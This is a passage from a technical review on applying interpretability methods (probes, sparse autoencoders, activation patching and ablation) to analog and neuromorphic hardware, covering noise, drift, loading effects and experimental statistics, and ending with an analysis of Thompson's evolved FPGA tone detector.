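Le Gallo and colleagues built a 64-core chip that, like many analog accelerators, converts signals to digital form between layers. Each row of each 256 by 256 array has its own converter, which produces two 12-bit counts, one for positive current and one for negative. A digital unit beside the array corrects the converter's gain and offset, optionally sets negative results to zero, and rounds to 8 bits. The cores send each other only these activations, as digital messages.

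A researcher could record either the 12-bit counts or the 8-bit messages, if the chip lets her read them out. The next layer receives the 8-bit messages. The 12-bit counts hold more detail, including negative values that the chip may discard, so a probe trained on them can find information that never reaches the next layer. When a layer is too large for one core, the chip splits it across cores and adds the partial sums on the way. She should then record after the last addition, because one core's output is only part of a neuron's input.

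These converters cause the ADC wall, and can take up to 60% of an accelerator's energy and nearly 80% of its area, according to *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025). *A Fully Hardware Implemented Accelerator Design in ReRAM Analog Computing without ADCs* (Dang, Li and Wang, 2024) proposes a chip without converters. Its neurons output 0 or 1 at random, with odds set by the strength of their input. Each run produces a string of bits, so estimating how strongly a neuron was driven requires averaging many runs. Averaging 100 runs gives a probability near one half to within about 0.05. The bits are easy to copy, though, so researchers can still read signals from a chip without converters.

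### Signals that stay physical

In other devices the signal remains a voltage or a beam of light from input to output. Some general-purpose analog computers make recording fairly easy. Their integrators, which accumulate a signal over time, have a halt mode that freezes the computation, and Ulmann and colleagues note that this is useful for reading out values. A circuit without a halt mode has to be recorded as it runs, and analog circuits can be very fast. Recording 1,000 points from each signal during a 10-microsecond run requires 100 million samples per second per signal.

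Internal signals are harder to record in optical devices. A detector can measure the light leaving a solid block of glass, but placing one inside would disturb the beam. In a photonic chip, designers can divert a little light at chosen points, but this weakens the light that continues. Ordinary detectors also measure brightness but not phase, which affects how beams combine later. The recorded signals may not correspond to individual neurons, but this matters less for probes than for other methods, because a probe needs only numbers that carry the information.

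Nanowire networks have few contacts for recording signals. Rager and Webster describe a network on a chip that can be measured only through several readout ports. The junctions between wires, where the network's behaviour arises, far outnumber these ports. If a probe trained on the port signals fails, the information may be missing from the network or only from the ports. On a digital model, a researcher can rule out the second explanation by recording every internal signal.

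### The loading effect

Adding more contacts causes a problem of its own, because an instrument draws current from the circuit it measures. A signal that reaches a point through a source resistance R_s, measured by an instrument with input resistance R_in, falls to

V_measured = V · R_in / (R_in + R_s)

Keysight's *Resistive Loading Effects* gives the example of an instrument whose input resistance is ten times the source resistance, which reads 9.09% low. A 1-volt signal with a source resistance of 100 kilohms reads 0.909 volts on a 1-megohm instrument and 0.990 volts on a 10-megohm one.

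Attaching the instrument lowers the voltage in the circuit itself, so everything downstream also receives 0.909 volts instead of 1 volt. The researcher is then studying a slightly different network from the one that runs without the instrument. Her probe won't reveal the difference, because a linear classifier can compensate for a constant 9% drop by scaling up a weight. She should compare the network's outputs with the instrument attached and detached.

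Instruments also add capacitance, which slows the signal to a rise time of about 2.2 times the resistance times the capacitance. In Keysight's *Combined Loading*, an 8-picofarad contact on a 100-ohm source limits the rise time to no less than about 1.8 nanoseconds. With 100 kilohms, the same contact raises that limit to about 1.8 microseconds, which could be a large part of a fast chip's run. Capacitance can also shift an oscillator's frequency or stop it from oscillating, according to Applied EE's *Probing Without Destroying the Circuit*, and test contacts disrupted Thompson's evolved tone detector too. Placing a small amplifier with a very high input resistance beside each point of interest avoids most of this, but the amplifiers take up area and power, and engineers have to design them into the chip.

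### How much noise a probe can tolerate

Suppose a probe has to tell two classes of input apart, such as past-tense and present-tense sentences. Let Δ be the list of differences between the two classes' average signals, one entry per recorded channel. Within each class the signals vary because the inputs vary, and the covariance matrix Σ describes this variation: its diagonal gives each channel's variance and its other entries describe how channels vary together. Noise from the hardware has a covariance matrix N. If the noise is independent of the inputs, the two matrices add, and the separation between the classes is

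d² = Δᵀ (Σ + N)⁻¹ Δ

The best linear probe has weights (Σ + N)⁻¹Δ. If the variation is roughly Gaussian and the classes are equally common, its accuracy is Φ(d/2). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and d is the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations, along the direction that best separates them.

Probes tolerate noise because they add up many channels, and independent errors largely cancel in the sum. In an example with 100 independent channels, each channel has a standard deviation of 1 and an average difference of 0.5 between the classes. One channel alone gives 60% accuracy. All 100 together give d² = 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the classes are d = 5 standard deviations apart and the accuracy is 99.4%. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every channel doubles the variance and halves d² to 12.5, but the accuracy is still 96%.

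Shared noise is much more harmful. Suppose a fluctuating supply voltage moves all 100 channels up and down together by only 0.5. Then d² = 25 / (1 + 100 × 0.25) = 0.96, and accuracy drops to 69%, because the classes also differ by a shift in all channels together, which the probe can't separate from the fluctuation. If half the channels rose and half fell between the classes, the same noise wouldn't reduce accuracy, since the best probe would subtract one half from the other, cancelling the fluctuation.

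The best probe weights depend on the device's noise, so researchers should train the probe on signals from the noisy device. For example, suppose the class means differ by 2 in channel A, which has a standard deviation of 1, and by only 0.05 in channel B, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. On a digital computer, the best probe gives B 250 times the weight of A and is 99.6% accurate. If the device adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each channel, this probe's accuracy falls to 61%, because the noise is larger than the difference in B that the probe relies on. A probe trained on the noisy signals relies mostly on A and is 85% accurate.

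A researcher collecting training data for a probe should mix the classes during recording. If she records every past-tense sentence in the morning and every present-tense one in the afternoon, the probe may learn to recognise the chip's drift instead of tense. Recording everything within an hour is also a mistake, because the data will contain little of the slow noise that comes from temperature, and the probe will not learn to avoid it.

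Averaging repeated runs before training a probe reduces the part of the noise N that is independent across runs, but the average of 100 runs may contain a faint signal that is unreadable in any single run. The network gets only one run to produce its answer, so it could not have used that signal reliably. Single-run recordings from a low-noise instrument are better evidence for claims about what later layers can use.

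### Four oscillators that recognise digits

In a 2025 experiment, a readout trained on a digital model failed on its analog copy, and a retrained one succeeded. Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues (2025), in *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network*, built a network of four nodes. Each node is a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring, that obeys

ẍ_i + 2γẋ_i + ω²x_i = Σ_{j≠i} V_ji x_j + I_i s(t)

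where x_i is the node's position, ω its natural frequency, γ its damping, V_ji the strength of the coupling from node j, and I_i the strength of its response to the input s(t).

The task was sequential MNIST, in which the network receives the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time. A linear readout then guesses the digit from the four final positions. The model had 66 trained parameters, 50 of them in the readout. Carvalho and colleagues first trained a digital version, which classified 59.24% of the images correctly. The score is low partly because they had to simplify the network to fit their hardware, removing the usual nonlinearity and all negative couplings.

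They then set the other 16 parameters on an analog computer, the anabrid Model-1, and ran the 10,000 test images through it. Each run lasted six seconds, and a logger recorded all four oscillators every 3 milliseconds. Before each run, they simulated the image on the digital model to find an input strength that would use the machine's signal range, −1 to 1, without exceeding it. The machine's signals are precise to about ±0.03.

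The analog waveforms mostly followed the digital ones. But when the team applied the digital model's readout to the analog signals, its answers matched the digital model's on only 2,839 images (28.39%), and 1,973 of those shared answers were correct. To find out why, the team mapped which combinations of the four positions the readout assigned to each digit. The regions for 0, 3, 7 and 9 were very small, so an error of a few hundredths could easily move a signal out of them. The digital readout depended on precision that the analog machine lacked, like the probe that relied on channel B.

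The team then discarded that readout and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with straight boundaries and as wide a margin as possible, on the analog signals. It reached about 74%. The figures in the discussion are 75.50% for the analog signals and 73.75% for a support vector machine trained on the digital model's signals.

Retraining also raised the digital model's accuracy, from 59.24% to 73.75%, so the original readout was poor even on the signals it was trained for. The analog recovery therefore probably comes partly from a better classifier and only partly from adapting to the hardware. Training a support vector machine on digital signals and testing it on analog ones would have separated these effects, but Carvalho and colleagues do not report this test. They also do not report how they split the images between training and testing, though a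 linear classifier with four inputs has little capacity to memorise thousands of images.

The result shows that the analog signals contain information about the digit and that a very simple classifier can read it, but it does not show how the circuit computes. Carvalho and colleagues describe their retrained system as a reservoir, and a reservoir can be useful without being trained. The same support vector machine might do nearly as well on four oscillators with random couplings. That comparison, which is also missing, would show how much the 16 trained parameters contributed. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), the field has no general logic for getting from interpretability results to claims about mechanism. Here, the next evidence would have to come from altering the oscillators' signals as well as recording them.

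An appendix describes a second network, in which the oscillators respond to each other's velocities instead of their positions. With a readout that also used the phase of each oscillation, the analog version agreed with its digital counterpart on 58.9% of images. Using the phase may have made the readout less fragile, but the coupling also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using the phase.

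### A second device, or the same device weeks later

A probe that works on one chip can fail on another, or on the same chip weeks later. Suppose a probe outputs "yes" when the current from column A exceeds the current from column B by more than 0.25 µA. For "yes" inputs the currents are 10.5 and 10 µA, and for "no" inputs both are 10 µA. After some weeks, column A loses 10% of its conductance and column B loses 7%. The difference is now 0.15 µA for "yes" inputs and −0.30 µA for "no" inputs, so the probe outputs "no" for everything. On a second chip that differs only in having 3% higher conductance in column A, the original probe would output "yes" for everything. In both cases the current difference still separates the two kinds of input, so moving the threshold restores the probe.

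Neuroscientists see the same problem in living animals and call it representational drift. In 2017, Laura Driscoll, Christopher Harvey and colleagues reported tracking neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for a month while the animals performed a familiar navigation task in virtual reality. The mice performed steadily, but the neurons that carried information about the task changed over the weeks. A decoder, as neuroscientists call a probe, would have become less accurate if it had been fitted to single neurons on the first day and never updated.

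Engineers who build brain-computer interfaces deal with this by recalibrating, which means having the user attempt known movements and then refitting the decoder. In 2020, Alan Degenhart, Byron Yu and colleagues showed in monkeys that a decoder can also be realigned without knowing the intended movements. Their method finds the few patterns that account for most of the neurons' shared activity, then rotates the new patterns to match the old ones so that the old decoder keeps working.

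Realignment should be easier on a chip than in a brain, because a researcher can repeat exactly the same inputs on a chip. She records the chip's signals x_old for a fixed set of calibration inputs on the first day, then records x_new for the same inputs weeks later. She uses least squares to fit a matrix A that maps x_new to x_old, and gives the probe A·x_new. For 256 channels she needs at least 256 inputs, or several times as many if the signals are noisy, but the inputs don't need labels. The same procedure can transfer a probe from one chip to another with the same programmed weights.

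Realignment corrects only the probe. The chip's later layers still receive the drifted signals, so the probe may still decode a concept perfectly while the network's answers get worse. If two networks were trained in place on different devices, a good fit would show only that the same information can be decoded from both, because each may compute it differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

Searches of arXiv found no study that trained a sparse autoencoder on an analog accelerator or used probes to interpret one, though such work may have been published elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from digital models with rounded weights. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) took a sparse autoencoder trained on the full-precision version of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and applied it unchanged to versions with lower-precision weights. A feature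 counted as surviving if its activity on the same text correlated above 0.9 with its original activity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Bits per weight | Features that survive | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, but nearly a fifth of the features had changed noticeably. At 6 bits, all the features that failed were blurred rather than lost, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. Features with higher peak activity lasted longer. At 6 bits, 92% of those in the top quarter survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

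Analog weight errors can be as large as 4-bit rounding errors, so an autoencoder trained on the digital original could perform about as badly on a chip as on a 4-bit model. Read noise would lower the correlations further. Even if a feature's underlying signal were unchanged, noise with more than about 23% of the signal's variance would push its correlation below 0.9 on a single run.

One remedy is to train a new autoencoder on the chip's own signals, as Carvalho and colleagues did with their readout. If it finds different features, either the hardware or the training may have caused the difference. Duan cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on identical data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. To check, a researcher can train two autoencoders on the digital original from different random starting points and measure how much they differ.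 If the chip's autoencoder differs from them by no more than they differ from each other, the researcher has no evidence that the hardware changed the features.

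## Ablation and patching when no run repeats exactly

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds in a signal, a researcher has to change the signal by ablation or activation patching and compare the output with that of an unchanged run.

### The three runs of a patching experiment

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The researcher first gives the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal signals (the clean run), then gives it "The Colosseum is in" and records the output (the altered run). The patched run repeats the altered run, except that one component, such as an attention head, outputs the value saved from the clean run. A fully successful patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

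Most patches move the answer only part of the way, so Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference (LD), which in this case is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". They then put the result on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1:

patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_clean − LD_altered)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and 0 in the patched run, the patch has restored half of the original behaviour.

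The subtraction in the numerator assumes that the patch is the only difference between the patched and altered runs. On an analog chip, the result also contains the read noise of both runs. The denominator is noisy too. If the clean and altered runs give similar outputs, dividing by their difference can produce a very large number, so it is safer to average the numerator and denominator separately before dividing.

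Patching also introduces error, both when the researcher records a signal and when she writes it back. If she reuses one recording in every patched run, averaging won't remove that recording's error, so she can make a fresh recording for each run instead. As a control, she can patch a signal with a recording of itself from the same prompt. This changes nothing in a digital model, but on a chip any average change in the output measures the error that the patching equipment introduces.

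### Digital models do not always repeat either

An online language model may give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most probable next token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

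Computers round as they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The lab found that a language model running normally gives identical results when the server processes an identical set of requests. This contradicts a common explanation for varying results, which was that parallel processors finish, and therefore add numbers, in an unpredictable order. Results vary because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer depends on how many other people are using it.

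To restore exact repetition, the lab rewrote the operations that sum long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applies the same approach to another widely used inference program.

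*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers change with the number or version of the graphics processors as well as with batch size, and that small rounding differences early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different chain. Researchers patching a digital model should therefore use the same machine, software and batch size for the patched and unpatched runs.

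With those precautions, a digital model repeats exactly, because its variation comes from the order of additions, which software can hold constant. Read noise on an analog chip comes from the physics of the memory cells. Engineers can reduce it but not eliminate it, so researchers have to work with averages.

### Patching as an experiment on averages

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, already write the importance of a component as a difference between two averages. They patch in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the clean one:

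S = E[Y(x, M(x_altered))] − E[Y(x, M(x))]

Here Y is the measured output, x is the clean prompt, M(x) is the component's normal signal, M(x_altered) is its signal on the altered prompt, and E is the expected value. On a digital model, every run of a single prompt gives the same output, so one run is enough to find each expected value. On an analog chip, the researcher has to estimate both expected values from repeated runs.

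Suppose she makes n patched runs and n unpatched runs, and the output varies from run to run with standard deviation σ. She estimates the effect as the difference between the two averages. If the runs are independent, this estimate has a variance of 2σ²/n. To detect a true effect of size δ, she needs about

n = 2 (z_(1−α/2) + z_power)² σ² / δ²

runs in each condition. The quantity α is the chance of a false alarm when the patch does nothing, and power is the chance of detecting a real effect. The two z values are the corresponding points on the normal distribution. For the conventional choices of 5% for α and 80% for power, they are 1.96 and 0.84.

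For example, with an effect of 0.05 and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 100, or about 1,570 runs in each condition. An effect half as large would need four times as many.

Researchers usually test many components, which increases the risk of false alarms. If a chip had 1,000 components and none of them mattered, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 50. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, here giving 0.00005. This raises the first z value from 1.96 to 4.06 and the required number of runs to about 4,800 in each condition. Zhang and Nanda used a simpler rule, counting an attention head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect. This works for exact effects, but if a chip's results were pure noise, about 45 of 1,000 components would still pass.

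With 4,800 patched and 4,800 unpatched runs for each of 1,000 components, the experiment takes 9.6 million runs. A chip that needs 10 microseconds per run would finish in 96 seconds. The four-oscillator network of Carvalho and colleagues took six seconds per image, so it would need 1.8 years. On a fast chip, loading inputs and changing patches through the surrounding digital electronics may well take longer than the analog computation.

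The researcher can save many runs by comparing every component's patched runs with the same large set of unpatched runs. About 78,000 shared unpatched runs, plus 2,500 patched runs for each component, give the same power, for a total of 2.6 million runs.

The formula requires a value for σ, which may vary across the chip. In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) simulated analog-style noise in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Noise in an early layer reduced accuracy more than the same noise in a later layer, because the layers in between amplified it. *ABNAT* (2026) reports that disturbance grows with depth, as Rahman and Qian found in transformers, and that it is greater in some attention heads than in others. A short pilot experiment on each component would show which ones need extra runs.

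### Variation between prompts

Patching results vary on digital models too, because a component's effect depends on the prompt. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. Exact patching took so much computation that they did this only for that model. The usual shortcut estimates all the effects at once from gradients. On a chip, those gradients would have to come from a fitted model of the device. In their tests, the shortcut was even less consistent, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average.

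This variation also changes the circuits that researchers report. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.561 across their models and tasks, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Hardware noise would probably lower the overlap further.

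Whether to repeat one prompt or use many depends on which source of variation is larger. In the illustration above, the effect is 0.05. If it varies between prompts by about half its size, or 0.025, that variation is far smaller than the hardware noise, which gives the difference between one patched run and one unpatched run a standard deviation of about 0.71. The researcher can therefore use a new prompt for every pair of runs with almost no loss of precision, and her result then applies to the task as a whole. On a much quieter chip with σ = 0.01, the prompts would be the larger source, and repeating the same prompt many times would waste runs. She should repeat one prompt only if her claim is about that prompt.

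Noise makes the size of a circuit harder to establish. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks that had all learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of units that, when patched, changed the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

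The paper also requires a claim to hold for every value in the confidence set, the range of values compatible with the data. Suppose two units count as enough if patching them succeeds more than 90% of the time, and on one chip it succeeds in 91% of 400 runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 94%, so the researcher can't say whether two units are enough. If the success rate stayed at 91%, she would need about 3,150 runs to put the whole interval above 90%.

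### Problems that averaging does not solve

Drift can look like an effect of patching if a researcher makes all the unpatched runs first and all the patched runs second. Suppose an experiment on phase-change memory starts an hour after programming and consists of 3,140 runs at six seconds each, which take 5.2 hours. With the drift coefficient of 0.006 mentioned earlier and an output of about 5, the average output is about 0.024 lower in the second half of the experiment than in the first. This false effect is half the size of the real one she is looking for, and making more runs in the same order would increase her confidence in the estimate without removing the error.

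She can fix this by interleaving the conditions. If she orders the runs unpatched, patched, patched, unpatched, and repeats the pattern, any steady drift affects both conditions equally. Randomising the order also protects her against periodic disturbances. Interleaving helps with slow noise too, because neighbouring runs share most of it. If half of the variance in the illustration came from slow noise that each patched run shared with its unpatched neighbour, 785 pairs would be enough.

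Some networks spread a computation over many components, each with a tiny effect. Detecting an effect of 0.005 would take about 157,000 runs per condition. If the effects of 100 such components add up, switching them all off together produces an effect of 0.5, which 16 runs per condition can detect. This would show that the group matters, but not what any one component does.

Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, developed another approach at Sandia National Laboratories, with analog networks as the motivating case. They estimate Sobol' indices, which give the share of the variation in a model's output that comes from each uncertain quantity, such as a conductance. The standard method sets these quantities to chosen values and needs N(d + 2) runs for d quantities, or about 10 million runs for 10,000 quantities and N = 1,000.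 It does not work for their analog networks, because they can't set the values at will. Their method lets all the quantities vary at random at once. For each one, it sorts the runs into bins according to the value that the quantity took, and calculates

S_i = 1 − (average output variance within the bins) / (total output variance)

The same N runs are used for all the quantities. If the quantities vary independently, the noise serves as an intervention. But the researcher must know the value of every quantity in every run, which is easy in a simulation and usually impossible on a chip. Tiny effects also remain a problem. In a test with 1,000 quantities, 990 of which had true indices of around 0.0001, the estimates from 1,000 runs added up to far more than 1, the theoretical maximum for their sum. Portone and colleagues therefore discard any index that they can't distinguish from zero.

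Redundancy can hide even an important component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads in language models, which take over when another attention head fails. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a backup hides 70% of an effect of 0.05, only 0.015 remains, and the number of runs needed rises from 1,570 to about 17,400. Algorithms for brain-inspired hardware often have redundancy by design. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) describes one that could lose up to 32% of its neurons before accuracy fell significantly, because the remaining neurons fired faster.

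If a backup component compensates completely for the ablated one, repeating the ablation won't reveal the ablated component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, in which either of two components is enough. Corrupting one of them in a clean run has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings back the behaviour. In an AND gate, both components are necessary, so corrupting one in a clean run disrupts the behaviour, while restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back. Researchers should try both directions before running more repeats.

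An average can also combine mechanisms that never operate together. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. The prompts fell into two groups by wording, and the two groups' circuits shared almost no connections. If the groups are equal in size and a component has an effect of 0.10 on one and none on the other, its average effect is 0.05, which is wrong for both.

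In a chaotic circuit, small differences grow in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate. Noise of 0.001 reaches 1 after 6.9/λ, and making the chip ten times quieter delays this by only 2.3/λ. Once the noise is that large, patched and unpatched runs are both scattered over the circuit's whole range. Their averages may be identical even though the patch changed the course of every run. The researcher can measure the output soon after the patch, before the noise has grown, or compare other properties of the runs, such as their spread or dominant frequency.

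### Putting a value into a chip

Repeating runs doesn't help if the researcher can't make the change she wants to test. On chips that send digital messages between layers, like the 64-core chip of Le Gallo and colleagues, digital-to-analog converters turn each message into a voltage at the input of the next layer. If she can replace a message, patching is straightforward, and rounding to 8 bits introduces an error of at most about 0.2% of the signal range. She can also send the old value to one component and the new value to the others. This refinement, called path patching, shows whether a signal acts directly or through an intermediate component.

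On a chip that keeps its signals analog, a researcher has to force a wire to a chosen voltage, and her equipment has to be strong enough to override the signal source. Forcing the wire may also affect the circuit before it, whereas a patch in a digital network affects only later steps. Path patching is harder because one wire carries the same voltage to every component it feeds. In optics, she would need to replace a beam with one of the right brightness and phase, and there may be no way to do this inside a solid block of glass.

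Ablation needs less equipment than patching because it only requires holding a wire at a constant voltage. Adrian Thompson did this to find the working parts of his evolved tone detector. The choice of voltage matters, though. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most signals in a network, and that replacing a signal with its average is slightly more principled. The same applies to a circuit, where 0 volts may be a strong signal if the wire normally sits at 1 volt.

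### One device or many

Device mismatch does not disturb a comparison on a single chip, because the patched and unpatched runs share it, but a second chip has different mismatch and is therefore a different network. *Robustness from structure* (2017) describes a test on an analog neuromorphic chip in which one hardware neuron served as each of a network's 50 hidden neurons in turn, over 50 runs. The researchers repeated the test with 38 different hardware neurons, and two of them performed no better than chance at the same task.

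For a claim about a whole chip design, the sample size is the number of chips. Suppose a researcher measures the effect of the same patch on five chips, with a million runs on each, and gets 0.05, 0.06, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.05. Each number is almost exact for its own chip. But the 95% confidence interval for the average effect across chips is about 0.03 to 0.07, and more runs on the same five chips would not narrow it.

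### Causal experiments on noisy brains

Neuroscientists have to draw causal conclusions without exact repetition, because an animal never responds to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares their interventions to those of interpretability researchers. One of neuroscientists' main tools is optogenetics, in which they insert a gene that makes neurons sensitive to light, then activate or suppress those neurons with a laser.

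Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, studied a brain area that responds to motion. Two monkeys watched moving dots and reported whether the dots were drifting left or right. On a random half of the trials, a laser suppressed a small cluster of neurons that preferred one direction. If the brain uses these neurons to make the decision, the monkeys should choose that direction less often when the laser is on.

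The experiment ran over 23 sessions and included 9,912 trials without the laser. The laser reduced the activity of the neurons at the site by 33% on average, but the reduction varied a lot. Where the reduction exceeded about 45%, the monkeys' choices shifted away from the preferred direction, as if the strength of the motion on the screen (the percentage of dots moving together) had changed by 2.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6, p = 0.001).

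Randomising the laser trials protects the comparison from drift in the animal's attention or the equipment. But the 2.1-point result comes only from laser trials with strong suppression, which Fetsch and colleagues selected afterwards using the recorded activity. This could have biased the result, because the activity of these neurons varies naturally and might be related to the monkey's choice even without the laser. To check, they randomly labelled half of the trials without the laser as laser trials and ran the same analysis, repeating this 100 times. The false effect was several times smaller than the real one and not statistically significant. A researcher who sorts a chip's runs by the size of some internal signal needs the same control.

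The effect also faded over the tens of minutes of each session. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later brain areas learned to rely less on the suppressed neurons. This doesn't always happen. *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation* reports an effect on the monkeys' vision that was consistent across about 1,000 trials. Interleaving can't correct for fading, because the effect itself is changing and an average over the session hides that change. A chip with fixed weights can't learn to work around a patch, but a chip that keeps learning in place might, so the researcher should switch off learning during the experiment if the hardware allows it, and otherwise plot the effect against time.

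## The analysis of Thompson's evolved tone-detecting chip

Adrian Thompson's tone detector is the classic case of a circuit that depended on the specific chip it was developed on. In the mid-1990s at the University of Sussex, Thompson had a computer find the circuit by trial and error on a real chip. By 1999, he and his colleague Paul Layzell had worked out most of how it operated, but not how it measured time.

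### How Thompson evolved the circuit

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory, so a computer can change the circuit by writing new bits. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes using a 10 by 10 corner of a 64 by 64 grid. Each cell connected only to its four neighbours, and could compute any logical function of two inputs and also pass signals straight through. Eighteen bits set up each cell, so 1,800 bits specified the whole circuit.

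The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by timing the wave, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responded in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times longer.

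The search used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by repeated selection and random change. It started with 50 random bit strings. In each generation, the computer loaded every string onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining strings, favoring high scorers, and randomly changing an average of 2.7 bits per string.

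To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

|k₁ Σ_(1 kHz) i_t − k₂ Σ_(10 kHz) i_t|

where i_t is the total for burst t. The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal, and Thompson set them so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output would score zero. The score rewarded small improvements. An earlier version, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed.

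After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 2,800 its only fault was rapid glitching on one tone, and the last rare errors disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000. At five seconds per circuit, it took two to three weeks.

The score did not require the circuit to behave like digital logic. A logic gate is an amplifier with such high gain that its output usually sits at one of two extreme voltages. Digital designers follow rules that keep it there, such as letting signals travel around a feedback loop only on clock ticks. The genetic algorithm had no such rules, and the best circuits of some intermediate generations produced waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer.

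### Dependence on the chip and the temperature

Thompson then loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another of the 50 circuits scored within 0.1% of perfect, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit also lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly. The evolved circuit also performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip.

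Device dependence was therefore a matter of degree. Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C, the range the population had experienced while evolving. At 31 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, and the two test tones were well within these ranges. Popular accounts make the dependence sound more absolute. For example, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, describes the circuit as working only at the specific temperatures in the lab.

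Outside that temperature range, the circuit still worked, but the frequencies at which its output switched rose and fell with the temperature. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts.

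### The clamping search

Thompson first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output. About half of the cells and wires were on no such path, so he removed them from the diagram. For the ablation, he used a program that repeatedly picked a cell at random, clamped its output to 0 or 1, and rescored the circuit with longer tests than those used during evolution. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place.

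Because the clamps accumulate, this search handles backup components better than clamping each cell on its own. Once one of two interchangeable cells is clamped, clamping the other visibly hurts performance. The search finds a set of cells that is enough for the task, but it doesn't show whether a different set would also be enough.

In the top-left corner of the circuit, clamping any one of several cells reduced the score by less than the measurement noise, so the program left all of them clamped, and together they caused a noticeable loss. For example, suppose the program releases a cell only if clamping it lowers the score by more than 1%. Eight cells that each contribute 0.2% would all stay clamped, lowering the score by 1.6%. If the program instead compares each score with that of the intact circuit, it eventually detects the loss, but it then releases only the cell it clamped last,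 which is no more important than the others, so the result depends on the order in which it picked the cells.

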